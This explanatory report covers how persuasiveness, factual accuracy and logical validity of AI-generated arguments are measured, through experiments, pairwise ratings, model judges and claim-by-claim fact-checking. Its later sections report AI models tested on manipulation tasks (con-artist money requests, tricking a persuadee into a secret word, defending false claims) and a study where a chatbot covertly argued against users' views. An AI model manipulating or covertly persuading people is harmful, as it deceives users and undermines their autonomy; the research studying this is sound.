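# Measuring the persuasiveness, factual accuracy and logical validity of AI-generated arguments

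## Three standards for judging an argument

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, so it can write prose on request. People ask these programs for arguments, such as the case for a policy, a reply to a friend's objection, or a campaign leaflet. Philosophers use the word "argument" for a set of statements in which some, the premises, offer support for another, the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives a similar definition.

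Researchers measure three properties of arguments written by language models. Persuasiveness is how far an argument changes what its audience believes or does. Factual accuracy is the degree to which its checkable claims are true. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Validity does not depend on whether the premises are actually true or whether the argument persuades anyone.

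Persuasiveness and accuracy come in degrees, while validity is all-or-nothing. An argument may shift opinion by two points on a hundred-point scale or by twenty, and seven of its ten checkable claims may be true. *Basic Logic Terminology*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, points out that only sentences, not arguments, can be true or false. An argument's accuracy is therefore a summary of how its individual sentences are rated, so an argument can be partly accurate.

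A single "quality" score may not show whether it reflects persuasiveness, factual accuracy or logical validity. The problem has become more pressing with the spread of model judges, which are language models that score or compare texts in place of human raters. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) made an early case for using language models this way in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*. They named two obstacles that had held the field back: researchers meant many different things by argument quality, and readers perceived it differently.

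### Four arguments about bus fares

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to cut the bus fare from $2 to $1. Suppose also that the following facts are true, whether or not anyone on the council knows them.

- The buses sell 500,000 tickets a year at $2, which brings in $1 million.
- At $1 they would sell 600,000 tickets and bring in $600,000, so the cut would cost the town $400,000 a year.
- The town can afford any measure that costs less than $500,000 a year.
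- Last May the council tried the $1 fare for a month, and the buses sold more tickets than in April. In the same month roadworks closed the main bridge to cars.
- Just over half of the residents want the cut.

Here are four short arguments that someone might put to the council.

- The budget argument: the town can afford any measure that costs less than $500,000 a year. Halving the fare would cost less than $500,000 a year. So the town can afford to halve the fare.
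- The doubling argument: if halving the fare doubles ticket sales, the town will lose no fare income by it. Halving the fare will double ticket sales. So the town will lose no fare income by it.
- The trial argument: the town halved the fare in May, and the buses sold more tickets than in April. So a lower fare sells more tickets.
- The popularity argument: every resident wants the fare halved. So the town can afford to halve it.

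| Argument | Premises | Inference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Both true | Valid | True |
| Doubling | One true, one false | Valid | False |
| Trial | True | Invalid | True |
| Popularity | False | Invalid | True |

Only the budget argument is sound, which means that it is valid and all its premises are true. Soundness guarantees a true conclusion, but validity alone does not. The doubling argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were, but ticket sales would in fact rise by a fifth, and the town would lose $400,000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives another example of a valid argument with a false conclusion. It concludes that every toaster is a time machine from the premises that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold is a time machine.

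The trial argument has the opposite fault. Its premises and conclusion are all true, but it is invalid. An argument is invalid if there is even one possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. In this case, the closed bridge could have pushed motorists onto the buses while the price made no difference. That is not what happened in the town, but the premises do not rule it out. Every statement in the argument would also pass a fact-check, since leaving out the bridge adds no false statement.

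The popularity argument is worthless, yet it has the same true conclusion as the budget argument. A councillor who refutes it has not shown that the town cannot afford the cut. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is not enough to reject the conclusion.

Real arguments are harder to mark than these because people leave premises out. Aristotle noted in *Rhetoric* that a speaker can show that Dorieus won a crown just by mentioning his victory at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that the prize there is a crown. A charitable reader could likewise complete the trial argument by adding the premise that ticket sales rise in a trial month only when the lower price has raised them. The argument would then be valid but have a dubious premise, so its fault would be factual rather than logical, even though its wording had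 not changed.

Massey draws a stronger conclusion from this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that we can establish that an argument is valid, by showing that it fits a valid form, but not that it is invalid. If an argument seems invalid, the most we can do is suspend judgement, because a better translation or another logical form may yet show that it is valid.

### Inductive strength and fallacies

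Most arguments in public life are not valid, but that is not always a fault. Huber's *Logic* (2006), an encyclopedia entry on inductive logic, explains that the conclusions people care about usually go beyond the premises they can know. For example, the council wants to know about next year, but no collection of facts about the past and present logically implies anything about the future.

For such arguments the relevant property is inductive strength, meaning how probable the premises make the conclusion when they do not guarantee it. If C is the conclusion and P is all the premises taken together, the usual measure is the conditional probability

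Pr(C | P) = Pr(C and P) / Pr(P).

Here is the calculation for the trial argument, using invented numbers. Before the trial, an economist on the council thinks there is an 80% chance that a lower fare sells more tickets. If it does, the probability that sales rise in a trial month is 0.95. If price makes no difference, the probability of a rise is still 0.85, because the bridge is closed. The probability of the conclusion given the premises is then (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85), or about 0.82. If the bridge had been open, the probability of a rise without any effect of price might have been only 0.3, and the same calculation would give about 0.93.

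The argument's strength is 0.82, but the economist started at 0.80, so the increase is only 0.02. Huber calls the strength absolute confirmation and the increase incremental confirmation. Incremental confirmation is easy to mistake for persuasiveness because both concern change, but it is the change that the premises warrant, given the economist's other beliefs, while persuasiveness is the change that actually occurs.

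The calculation also depends on the economist's starting probabilities. A colleague who started with different ones would get a different strength from the same text. According to Huber, modern writers on inductive logic treat almost any starting probabilities as admissible on purely logical grounds, so there may be no single correct figure for an argument's inductive strength.

A fallacy is a recognised pattern of reasoning in which the premises do not support the conclusion as they appear to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a similar working definition, an argument that seems better than it is. Formal fallacies have an identifiable invalid form. For example, someone might reason that doubling sales would protect the town's income, that sales will not double, and that the income is therefore unprotected. This is invalid because something else might protect it.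 Other fallacies are informal. The trial argument treats what came after the fare cut as its effect, which textbooks call *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, and the popularity argument uses popular opinion as evidence about a budget.

An argument can be invalid without being a fallacy. Data from fifty towns that cut their fares would not make an argument about this town valid, but nobody would call it a fallacy to rely on them. Begging the question, where the conclusion is already among the premises, is a standard textbook fallacy but is formally valid, since any statement implies itself. Whether an argument is fallacious also depends on its content. If the bridge had been open, the trial would have been decent evidence, although the argument would have had the same form. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and colleagues have used probability theory to make this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia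 of Philosophy's summary, they found that many so-called fallacies can raise the probability of a conclusion considerably.

### Persuasiveness needs an audience

The table above has no column for persuasiveness because the listed facts don't show whether an argument persuades. A logician who has never met anyone from the town can judge the inferences, and an auditor with the accounts and a survey can check the premises. But a statement is, in Aristotle's words, "persuasive because there is somebody whom it persuades", so to test persuasiveness someone has to present the argument to people and find out what they believe or do as a result.

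Any of the four arguments could persuade or fail to persuade, depending on the listener. The budget argument is sound, but it won't persuade a councillor who already knows the town can afford the cut and wants to spend the money on schools. The doubling argument promises something for nothing, which will attract some listeners and make others suspicious. The trial argument may seem like common sense to people who have forgotten about the bridge, but it won't to a motorist who took the bus throughout May because of the roadworks. Even the popularity argument might sway a resident who assumes the neighbours have looked at the accounts.

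Much of what makes an argument persuasive lies outside its reasoning. Aristotle listed three sources of persuasion in a speech: the speaker's character, the audience's emotional state, and the argument itself. Wachsmuth and colleagues reviewed two earlier studies of how audiences respond to arguments and reported that characteristics of the audience often mattered more than the choice of language.

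Persuasiveness can be studied in general even though it varies between listeners. Aristotle compared rhetoric to medicine, which studies what will cure a class of patients rather than what will cure one patient, such as Socrates. The average change in opinion across a defined group is a good measurement, but it applies only to that group and can hide members whose opinions moved the other way.

Logic and rhetoric are separate subjects largely because of Aristotle, who wrote separate treatises on them. In the *Prior Analytics*, he defined a deduction as speech in which, once certain things have been supposed, something different "results of necessity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Logic* equates this necessity with the modern idea that the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. The match is imperfect because Aristotle requires the conclusion to differ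 from the premises, so an argument that begs the question is not a deduction for him. His definition does not mention a listener. He defined rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric*, persuasiveness has the role in rhetoric that conclusiveness has in logic, and rhetoric as such is neutral between true and false positions.

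Aristotle also considered whether an argument's premises are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his *Topics* he sorts deductions by whether their premises are true or merely acceptable to most people or to the wise. He separates these from supposed deductions whose conclusions do not necessarily follow.

### Should good reasons not persuade?

An old and serious objection to judging persuasiveness, truth and validity separately is that to argue is to offer reasons, and a good reason ought to change a person's mind. An account of persuasion that treats a proof and a slogan alike therefore seems to miss the purpose of arguing. Aristotle had some sympathy with this objection. He held that people are most fully persuaded when they think a thing has been demonstrated, and that true and better things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". The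 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Jürgen Habermas in the same tradition, with his phrase about the "unforced force of the better argument", and cites experiments in which good arguments often swayed people. If the objection is right, measuring how far an argument moves a reasonable audience already measures how good it is, and separate scores for truth and validity add little.

Even if a sound argument ought to persuade anyone who can see that its premises are true and its conclusion follows, it may not persuade a particular audience, because some audiences can't see this. Aristotle held that people are persuaded when they consider something demonstrated, and a convincing fallacy produces the same impression. He also warned that even the most exact knowledge does not make it easy to convince some audiences.

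The objection does show that the properties may well go together, and nothing in their definitions rules that out. Age and height are different quantities, yet age predicts height well among schoolchildren and hardly at all among adults. The link between the properties of an argument may likewise depend on the audience. If the townspeople checked every figure and noticed every bad inference, the budget argument might beat its three rivals at every meeting, though someone would still have to observe the meetings to find out. The doubling argument might win in a town of hurried readers.

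So the relation between the standards has to be measured, and it may differ between audiences and topics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "to a large extent an empirical question" whether good arguments persuade, and the research it cites is mixed. A study of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view suggests that facts and evidence can be effective. Work on motivated reasoning suggests that arguments do little to change beliefs that people treat as part of their identity, such as political and religious ones, though that work has its critics. Any such study needs to score each standard independently, because if a rater marks an argument as valid because it was convincing, the two scores will agree whether or not the argument is valid.

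## Measuring how far an argument moves its audience

Experiments that measure how an argument changes people's opinions are slow and expensive, so researchers often instead ask people which of two arguments is more persuasive, or have a language model judge the arguments or stand in for the audience.

### Belief-change experiments

A researcher first asks participants to rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the council should halve the bus fare", from 0 to 100. The researcher then randomly assigns each participant to read either the argument (the treatment group) or something unrelated (the control group). Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The argument's effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's.

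Suppose 100 residents read the budget argument and another 100, the control group, read an article about garden birds. Both groups start at an average of 48. The group that read the argument rises 9 points to 57. The control group rises 2 points to 50, perhaps because answering the question once had made them think about bus fares. The argument's effect is therefore 7 points rather than 9.

A seven-point effect measured in 200 people is weak evidence that the argument changed opinions. If opinions have a standard deviation of 28 points (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −1 to 15, so the argument may have had no effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about 4.5 to 9.5. Researchers can narrow it further by adjusting for each person's initial answer. To compare studies that used different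 scales, they often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which gives 0.25 here.

Most recent experiments on AI use conversations instead of leaflets. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared 19 models this way, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven newer ones with 19,145 participants. In a conversation the persuader can answer objections and switch arguments, so the score measures the persuader rather than any single argument.

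### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Each participant chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and the researchers did not say which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the conversation typically lasted 14 minutes.

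The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. Some debaters later received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments.

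In the first two experiments the AI systems moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points. Every group of experts did worse.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | not given here | not given here | 5.9 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

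The last row comes from a test of why the AI won. Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly the coached debaters' message length and speed, it only tied with them. The restriction also cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, which this report calls information density, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in information density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

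That makes information a good candidate for the cause, but the restriction changed speed, length and content together. The data also don't show why more claims would persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. The chat interface may also have put human persuaders at a disadvantage, because they could not paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

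The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Behaviour is worth measuring separately from opinion because effects on opinion may not predict effects on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of their two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinion and the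 effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

These are small sets, and the eight strategies all raised signing by similar amounts (16 to 24 points), so a correlation would be hard to detect. The results for supplying information about the issue are more telling, because that strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures. Opinions also moved mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

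### Pairwise ratings and the Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise rating does without the before-and-after questions. A rater reads two arguments and picks the more persuasive one. After collecting many such choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn them into one strength score per argument. If the strengths of arguments i and j are s<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub>, the probability that a rater prefers i is

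P(i beats j) = s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>j</sub>).

Suppose raters prefer the budget argument to the trial argument 60% of the time, and the trial argument to the popularity argument two thirds of the time. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 fit both results, since 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6 and 2/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.67. The formula then predicts that the budget argument will beat the popularity argument with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, although nobody has compared those two. Real choices rarely fit any set of strengths exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

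*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) ranked 1,271 arguments using only 13,952 comparisons, fewer than 2% of the possible pairs. A language model judged each compared pair three times, and the paper used the majority answer.

The strengths are only relative, so multiplying them all by ten changes none of the probabilities, and the top argument in a weak set may persuade nobody. The formula also assumes that a single scale underlies the choices. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce those preferences.

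Raters often disagree about which argument is more persuasive. In a study for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of raters agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Such low agreement is compatible with a real difference between the arguments. If each rater independently has a two-thirds probability of picking the stronger argument, two raters will agree only about 56% of the time, but the majority of a hundred raters will almost always pick the stronger one. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) also reports low agreement on the debate platform PERSUASIO, but a stable overall ranking of debaters.

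Even a stable ranking measures only rated persuasiveness, meaning how persuasive people say an argument is. A resident who already wants cheaper buses may rate an argument for them nine out of ten without changing their mind at all. Other raters may be guessing what would persuade their neighbours, or rewarding good prose.

Some evidence supports ratings. A meta-analysis of 40 results, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But this correlation is across people, and choosing between two leaflets requires a comparison of the leaflets themselves. In the following invented example, three residents read each leaflet, rate it out of ten, and then report their opinion again.

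| Leaflet | Ratings | Average rating | Change in opinion, same readers | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
| B | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Across the six readers, ratings and changes in opinion have a correlation of about 0.66. A council that picked the leaflet with the better ratings would still pick the one that changed opinions less. To test whether ratings can be used to choose between arguments, researchers need to rank many arguments by average rating and by average change in opinion, then compare the two rankings.

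### Model judges and simulated persuadees

A model judge can compare two arguments or score a whole conversation. A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. Researchers ask for its opinion before and after the model under test argues with it. Such tests are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and they let researchers study fraud and deception, which would be unethical to try on people.

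It is doubtful that models standing in for human readers react as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view and mark the replies that succeed. The models were given 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one unsuccessful, and asked to play the original poster and say whether each reply had changed their view. The best model was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models accepted far too many replies and others rejected far too many, but they agreed with one another much more than with the original posters. Agreement between two model judges is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

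A stranger reading the same posts might not do much better, since it is hard to guess what will change a particular person's mind. Models are better at predicting ratings. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 72% of pairs. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that it is easier to predict what people will call persuasive than what will persuade them.

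### Nine automated tests of the same fifteen models

If automated persuasion tests all measured the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. To check this, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models. When a test needed a simulated persuadee or a model judge, they used the same one for every model.

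| Test | Task for the model | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Change in that person's stated intentions |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Change in the simulated persuadee's stated support |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Model judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 |
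| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | Model judge's rating from 1 to 5 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Model trained on human pairwise ratings |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Whether the persuadee gives the false answer |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Shift of the other two debaters towards it |
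| MakeMePay | Play a con artist asking for money | Dollars the persuadee gives |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret word unawares | Share of games won |

Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The researchers measured agreement between tests with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average over pairs of tests was 0.25.

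Chance is unlikely to explain why the average correlation was as low as 0.25. Eight of the tests gave consistent rankings when the researchers split their items in half, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29. Both averages exclude Mislead Debate, which was less consistent. Most of the agreement came from small models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. Among the five frontier models, the average correlation was zero. Five models are very few to rank, and the simulated persuadee, GPT-4.1 mini, may have been too weak to tell strong persuaders apart. Still, regulators care most about the strongest models, and the choice of test could determine which of these looks most dangerous.

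Refusals explain part of the disagreement. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play MakeMeSay at all, and the main analysis scored refusals the same as attempts that had no effect. When the researchers excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

That count misses models that decline without saying so. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, the simulated persuadee gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If no correction led the persuadee to give the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall success rate would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model with the median 63% success rate that declined only 12% of the time would reach 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%, so the less persuasive model would score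 higher because it defended the claim more often.

So the score mixes a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so. This combined score may be what a developer wants when deciding whether to release a model, because it describes how the model behaves when asked. But anyone worried that users could bypass the safeguards needs to know the model's ability separately. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that developers can measure ability by testing a model before its final safety training, while academic studies test the released version.

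Researchers can also measure how willing a model is to attempt persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues counted attempts, whether or not they worked. They reported that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues for counting attempts because one that seems to fail in a test may still raise doubts or influence a more vulnerable person.

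General capability also affects the scores. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave the fifteen models one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions, then ranked them by the combined results. This ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on Subjective Opinion, so that test measures little about persuasion that a general exam would not. The correlation was −0.57 on False Claim, largely because the more capable models declined more often. Controlling for capability lowered the average agreement between tests from 0.25 to 0.15.

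The five tests of open persuasion agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.56, while the three reliable tests of manipulation did not agree with each other or with any of the other tests. This fits the idea that open persuasion follows capability, while manipulation also depends on which tasks each model will accept. With only eight tests, though, the split was not statistically significant after correcting for the eighteen groupings the researchers had tried.

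### From paid experiments to ordinary life

The belief-change experiments above used paid volunteers, who in ordinary life could end the conversation or never start it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to normal use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

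The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, with a confidence interval that extended to zero. On a question about a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects correspond to shifts in support of 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that four in ten users in the hidden-argument group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the estimated effect on users who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also shorter, typically taking up 54 words of a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words for the open arguments.

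Persuasive effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

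Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. They cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. On this reading, the large effects are real, but few people will have the conversations that produce them.

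The field results can also be read less reassuringly. The chatbot was told to be discreet, covered only one topic and had no special training in persuasion, so the experiment may be weak evidence about a campaign that argues openly. Simon himself cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. An effect of 1.9 points ten months after one 14-minute chat is also large if people go on to have many more chats, though it is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. In the field experiment, users whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings for its hidden arguments did not move further, but those arguments were brief asides.

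Much of the disagreement is about exposure. If a conversation moves voters by 10 points, the average voter moves by half a point when 5% of voters have one and by 5 points when 50% do. The field experiment gives a low figure for hidden persuasion on one topic, among people the researchers paid to use the chatbot. It doesn't show how many people would accept an openly persuasive chat from a campaign or a charity.

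## Measuring whether an argument's claims are true

To find out whether an argument's claims are true, researchers usually split the text into separate claims, discard those that nobody could check, look for evidence on the rest, score each one, and combine the scores.

### Checking a text claim by claim

This method took its present form in 2023 with FActScore, by Sewon Min and colleagues. FActScore splits a model's text into "atomic facts" and checks each one against a trusted source (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025, *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*). The score is the share of facts that the source supports. SAFE, a 2024 successor by Jerry Wei and colleagues, also gives credit for the number of supported claims, up to a target. With a target of 40, a text with 30 supported claims gets 75% of that credit. VeriScore, another 2024 successor, by Yixiao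 Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims.

Mistakes can occur at every step. Suppose a leaflet about bus fares says, "Last May the council halved the fare and sales doubled, because people want cheaper buses. It's only fair," but sales actually rose by a quarter.

Scores depend on how the text is split into claims, as earlier work cited by Wanner and colleagues shows. If only half of "the council halved the fare and sales doubled" is true, the sentence scores zero when checked as one claim and 50% when checked as two. Splitting also removes context, since "sales doubled" on its own leaves out which sales, where and when. It can remove the reasoning too. When an argument is split into "the council halved the fare", "sales doubled" and "people want cheaper buses", the word "because" is lost, so nobody checks whether one thing caused another. Researchers are still working on the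 trade-off between small claims and lost context, as in *TriQua* (2026).

The next step is to discard claims that can't be checked, such as the leaflet's "It's only fair", which is a value judgement. A checker who keeps it will find no evidence for it and lower the leaflet's accuracy score, while a checker who discards it won't. Two careful checkers can therefore give the leaflet different scores even if they agree on all the facts.

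The next step is to search for evidence, where the main danger is treating a claim as false because the search found nothing. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) used separate labels for claims that the evidence contradicted and claims that it neither supported nor contradicted. The second label was the most common for all six models tested. On biographies, the evidence supported only 13% of the claims by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Wanner and colleagues, using FActScore, found support for 84% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers to open-ended questions, some of which also asked for biographies. The models and questions differed, but the evidence available to each checker probably explains more of the gap of about 70 points than the models do.

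### How one study checked 466,769 claims

The largest application to persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which used GPT-4o to extract claims from 668,823 messages that AI models had sent during the experiments. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep any place, date or source that affected a claim's meaning, to rewrite vague phrases such as "your area" so that each claim could stand alone, and to skip anything obvious or very widely known. It extracted 466,769 claims, about seven for every ten messages.

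A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short explanation with links to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

The instructions defined only the two ends of the scale, so a score of 60 might mean that a claim is probably true, that it is true but exaggerated, or that half of it is right. Under the cut-off, 51 counts the same as 100, and 50 the same as 0. This seems to have had little effect on the study's comparisons between models, because the researchers repeated them with the average scores and got essentially the same results. The 81% is less robust, since it would change if the checker were slightly more lenient or strict around the middle of the scale.

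The conversations ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and the checking from April to May 2025, so a claim about the latest hospital waiting times could also have been true when it was made but out of date when GPT-4o checked it.

To compare models, the researchers calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation and averaged those shares, leaving out conversations with no claims. A conversation with one claim therefore counts as much as a conversation with twenty. Suppose a model makes a single claim, which is true, in its first conversation and twenty claims, ten of them true, in its second. The average of the two shares is 75%, but only 11 of the 21 claims, or 52%, are true. The average describes a typical conversation, but a reader who wants to know how much false information a talkative model spreads needs the share of all claims that are true.

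### What agreement with fact-checkers establishes

To test the procedure, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in each of 198 GPT-4o messages and rate the claims' accuracy from 0 to 100. The average of the two fact-checkers' answers correlated with the model's answers at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

The two professional fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with each other, while the model's had a correlation of 0.69 with one fact-checker's and 0.84 with the other's. For claim counts, the correlation was 0.78 between the two fact-checkers, and the model's correlations with them were 0.93 and 0.69. On these messages, the model agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as they agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it can rank messages from less to more accurate. Checking nearly half a million claims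 by hand would have been impractical.

However, a correlation doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. In this invented example, the model scores every message 15 points higher than the fact-checkers do.

| Message | Fact-checkers' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 55 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 85 |
| 5 | 80 | 95 |

The correlation is 1, yet the fact-checkers score two of the five messages above 50 and the model scores four above 50. A constant error like this would cancel out when researchers compare two persuaders' average scores, but it would make a headline figure such as 81% wrong. To rule it out, readers need to know how often the fact-checkers and the model scored a message on the same side of 50.

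The choice of messages probably also raised the correlation. The researchers picked them so that the model's accuracy scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100. This was sensible, because a random sample would have contained few inaccurate messages to test the checker on. But it is easier to tell very accurate messages from very inaccurate ones than to rank messages that are all fairly accurate. If scores in ordinary conversations were half as spread out and the disagreements stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.84 would fall to about 0.61.

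The validation also compared scores for whole messages, not individual claims. If a message has two claims and the model rates them 100 and 0 while a fact-checker rates them 0 and 100, both averages are 50 and the two appear to agree. Two people can also each count five claims in a message without counting the same five. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, but the study used 19 models, so the validation can't show whether the checker judged the other models' messages equally well.

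### Factuality benchmarks since 2025

Developers now report factual accuracy mostly through standard tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four of them, all built at Google. Grounding tests whether a long answer sticks to a supplied document. Multimodal covers questions about images, Parametric covers facts recalled from memory, and Search covers questions for which the model can use a search tool. These were the scores, in per cent, for five of the fifteen models in December 2025.

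| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The overall score is a plain average, which hides differences between the individual scores. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall but did worse than its predecessor at sticking to a document, which may matter more than the overall score to someone who wants an argument based on a particular report.

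An answer passes the image test only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing known about the image. One answer described a mural correctly on all four essential points but failed because it said the artist's name was in white in the corner, when it was in black below the painting. A model judge makes these decisions, and human annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported, so some of the low scores on this test may be the judge's mistakes.

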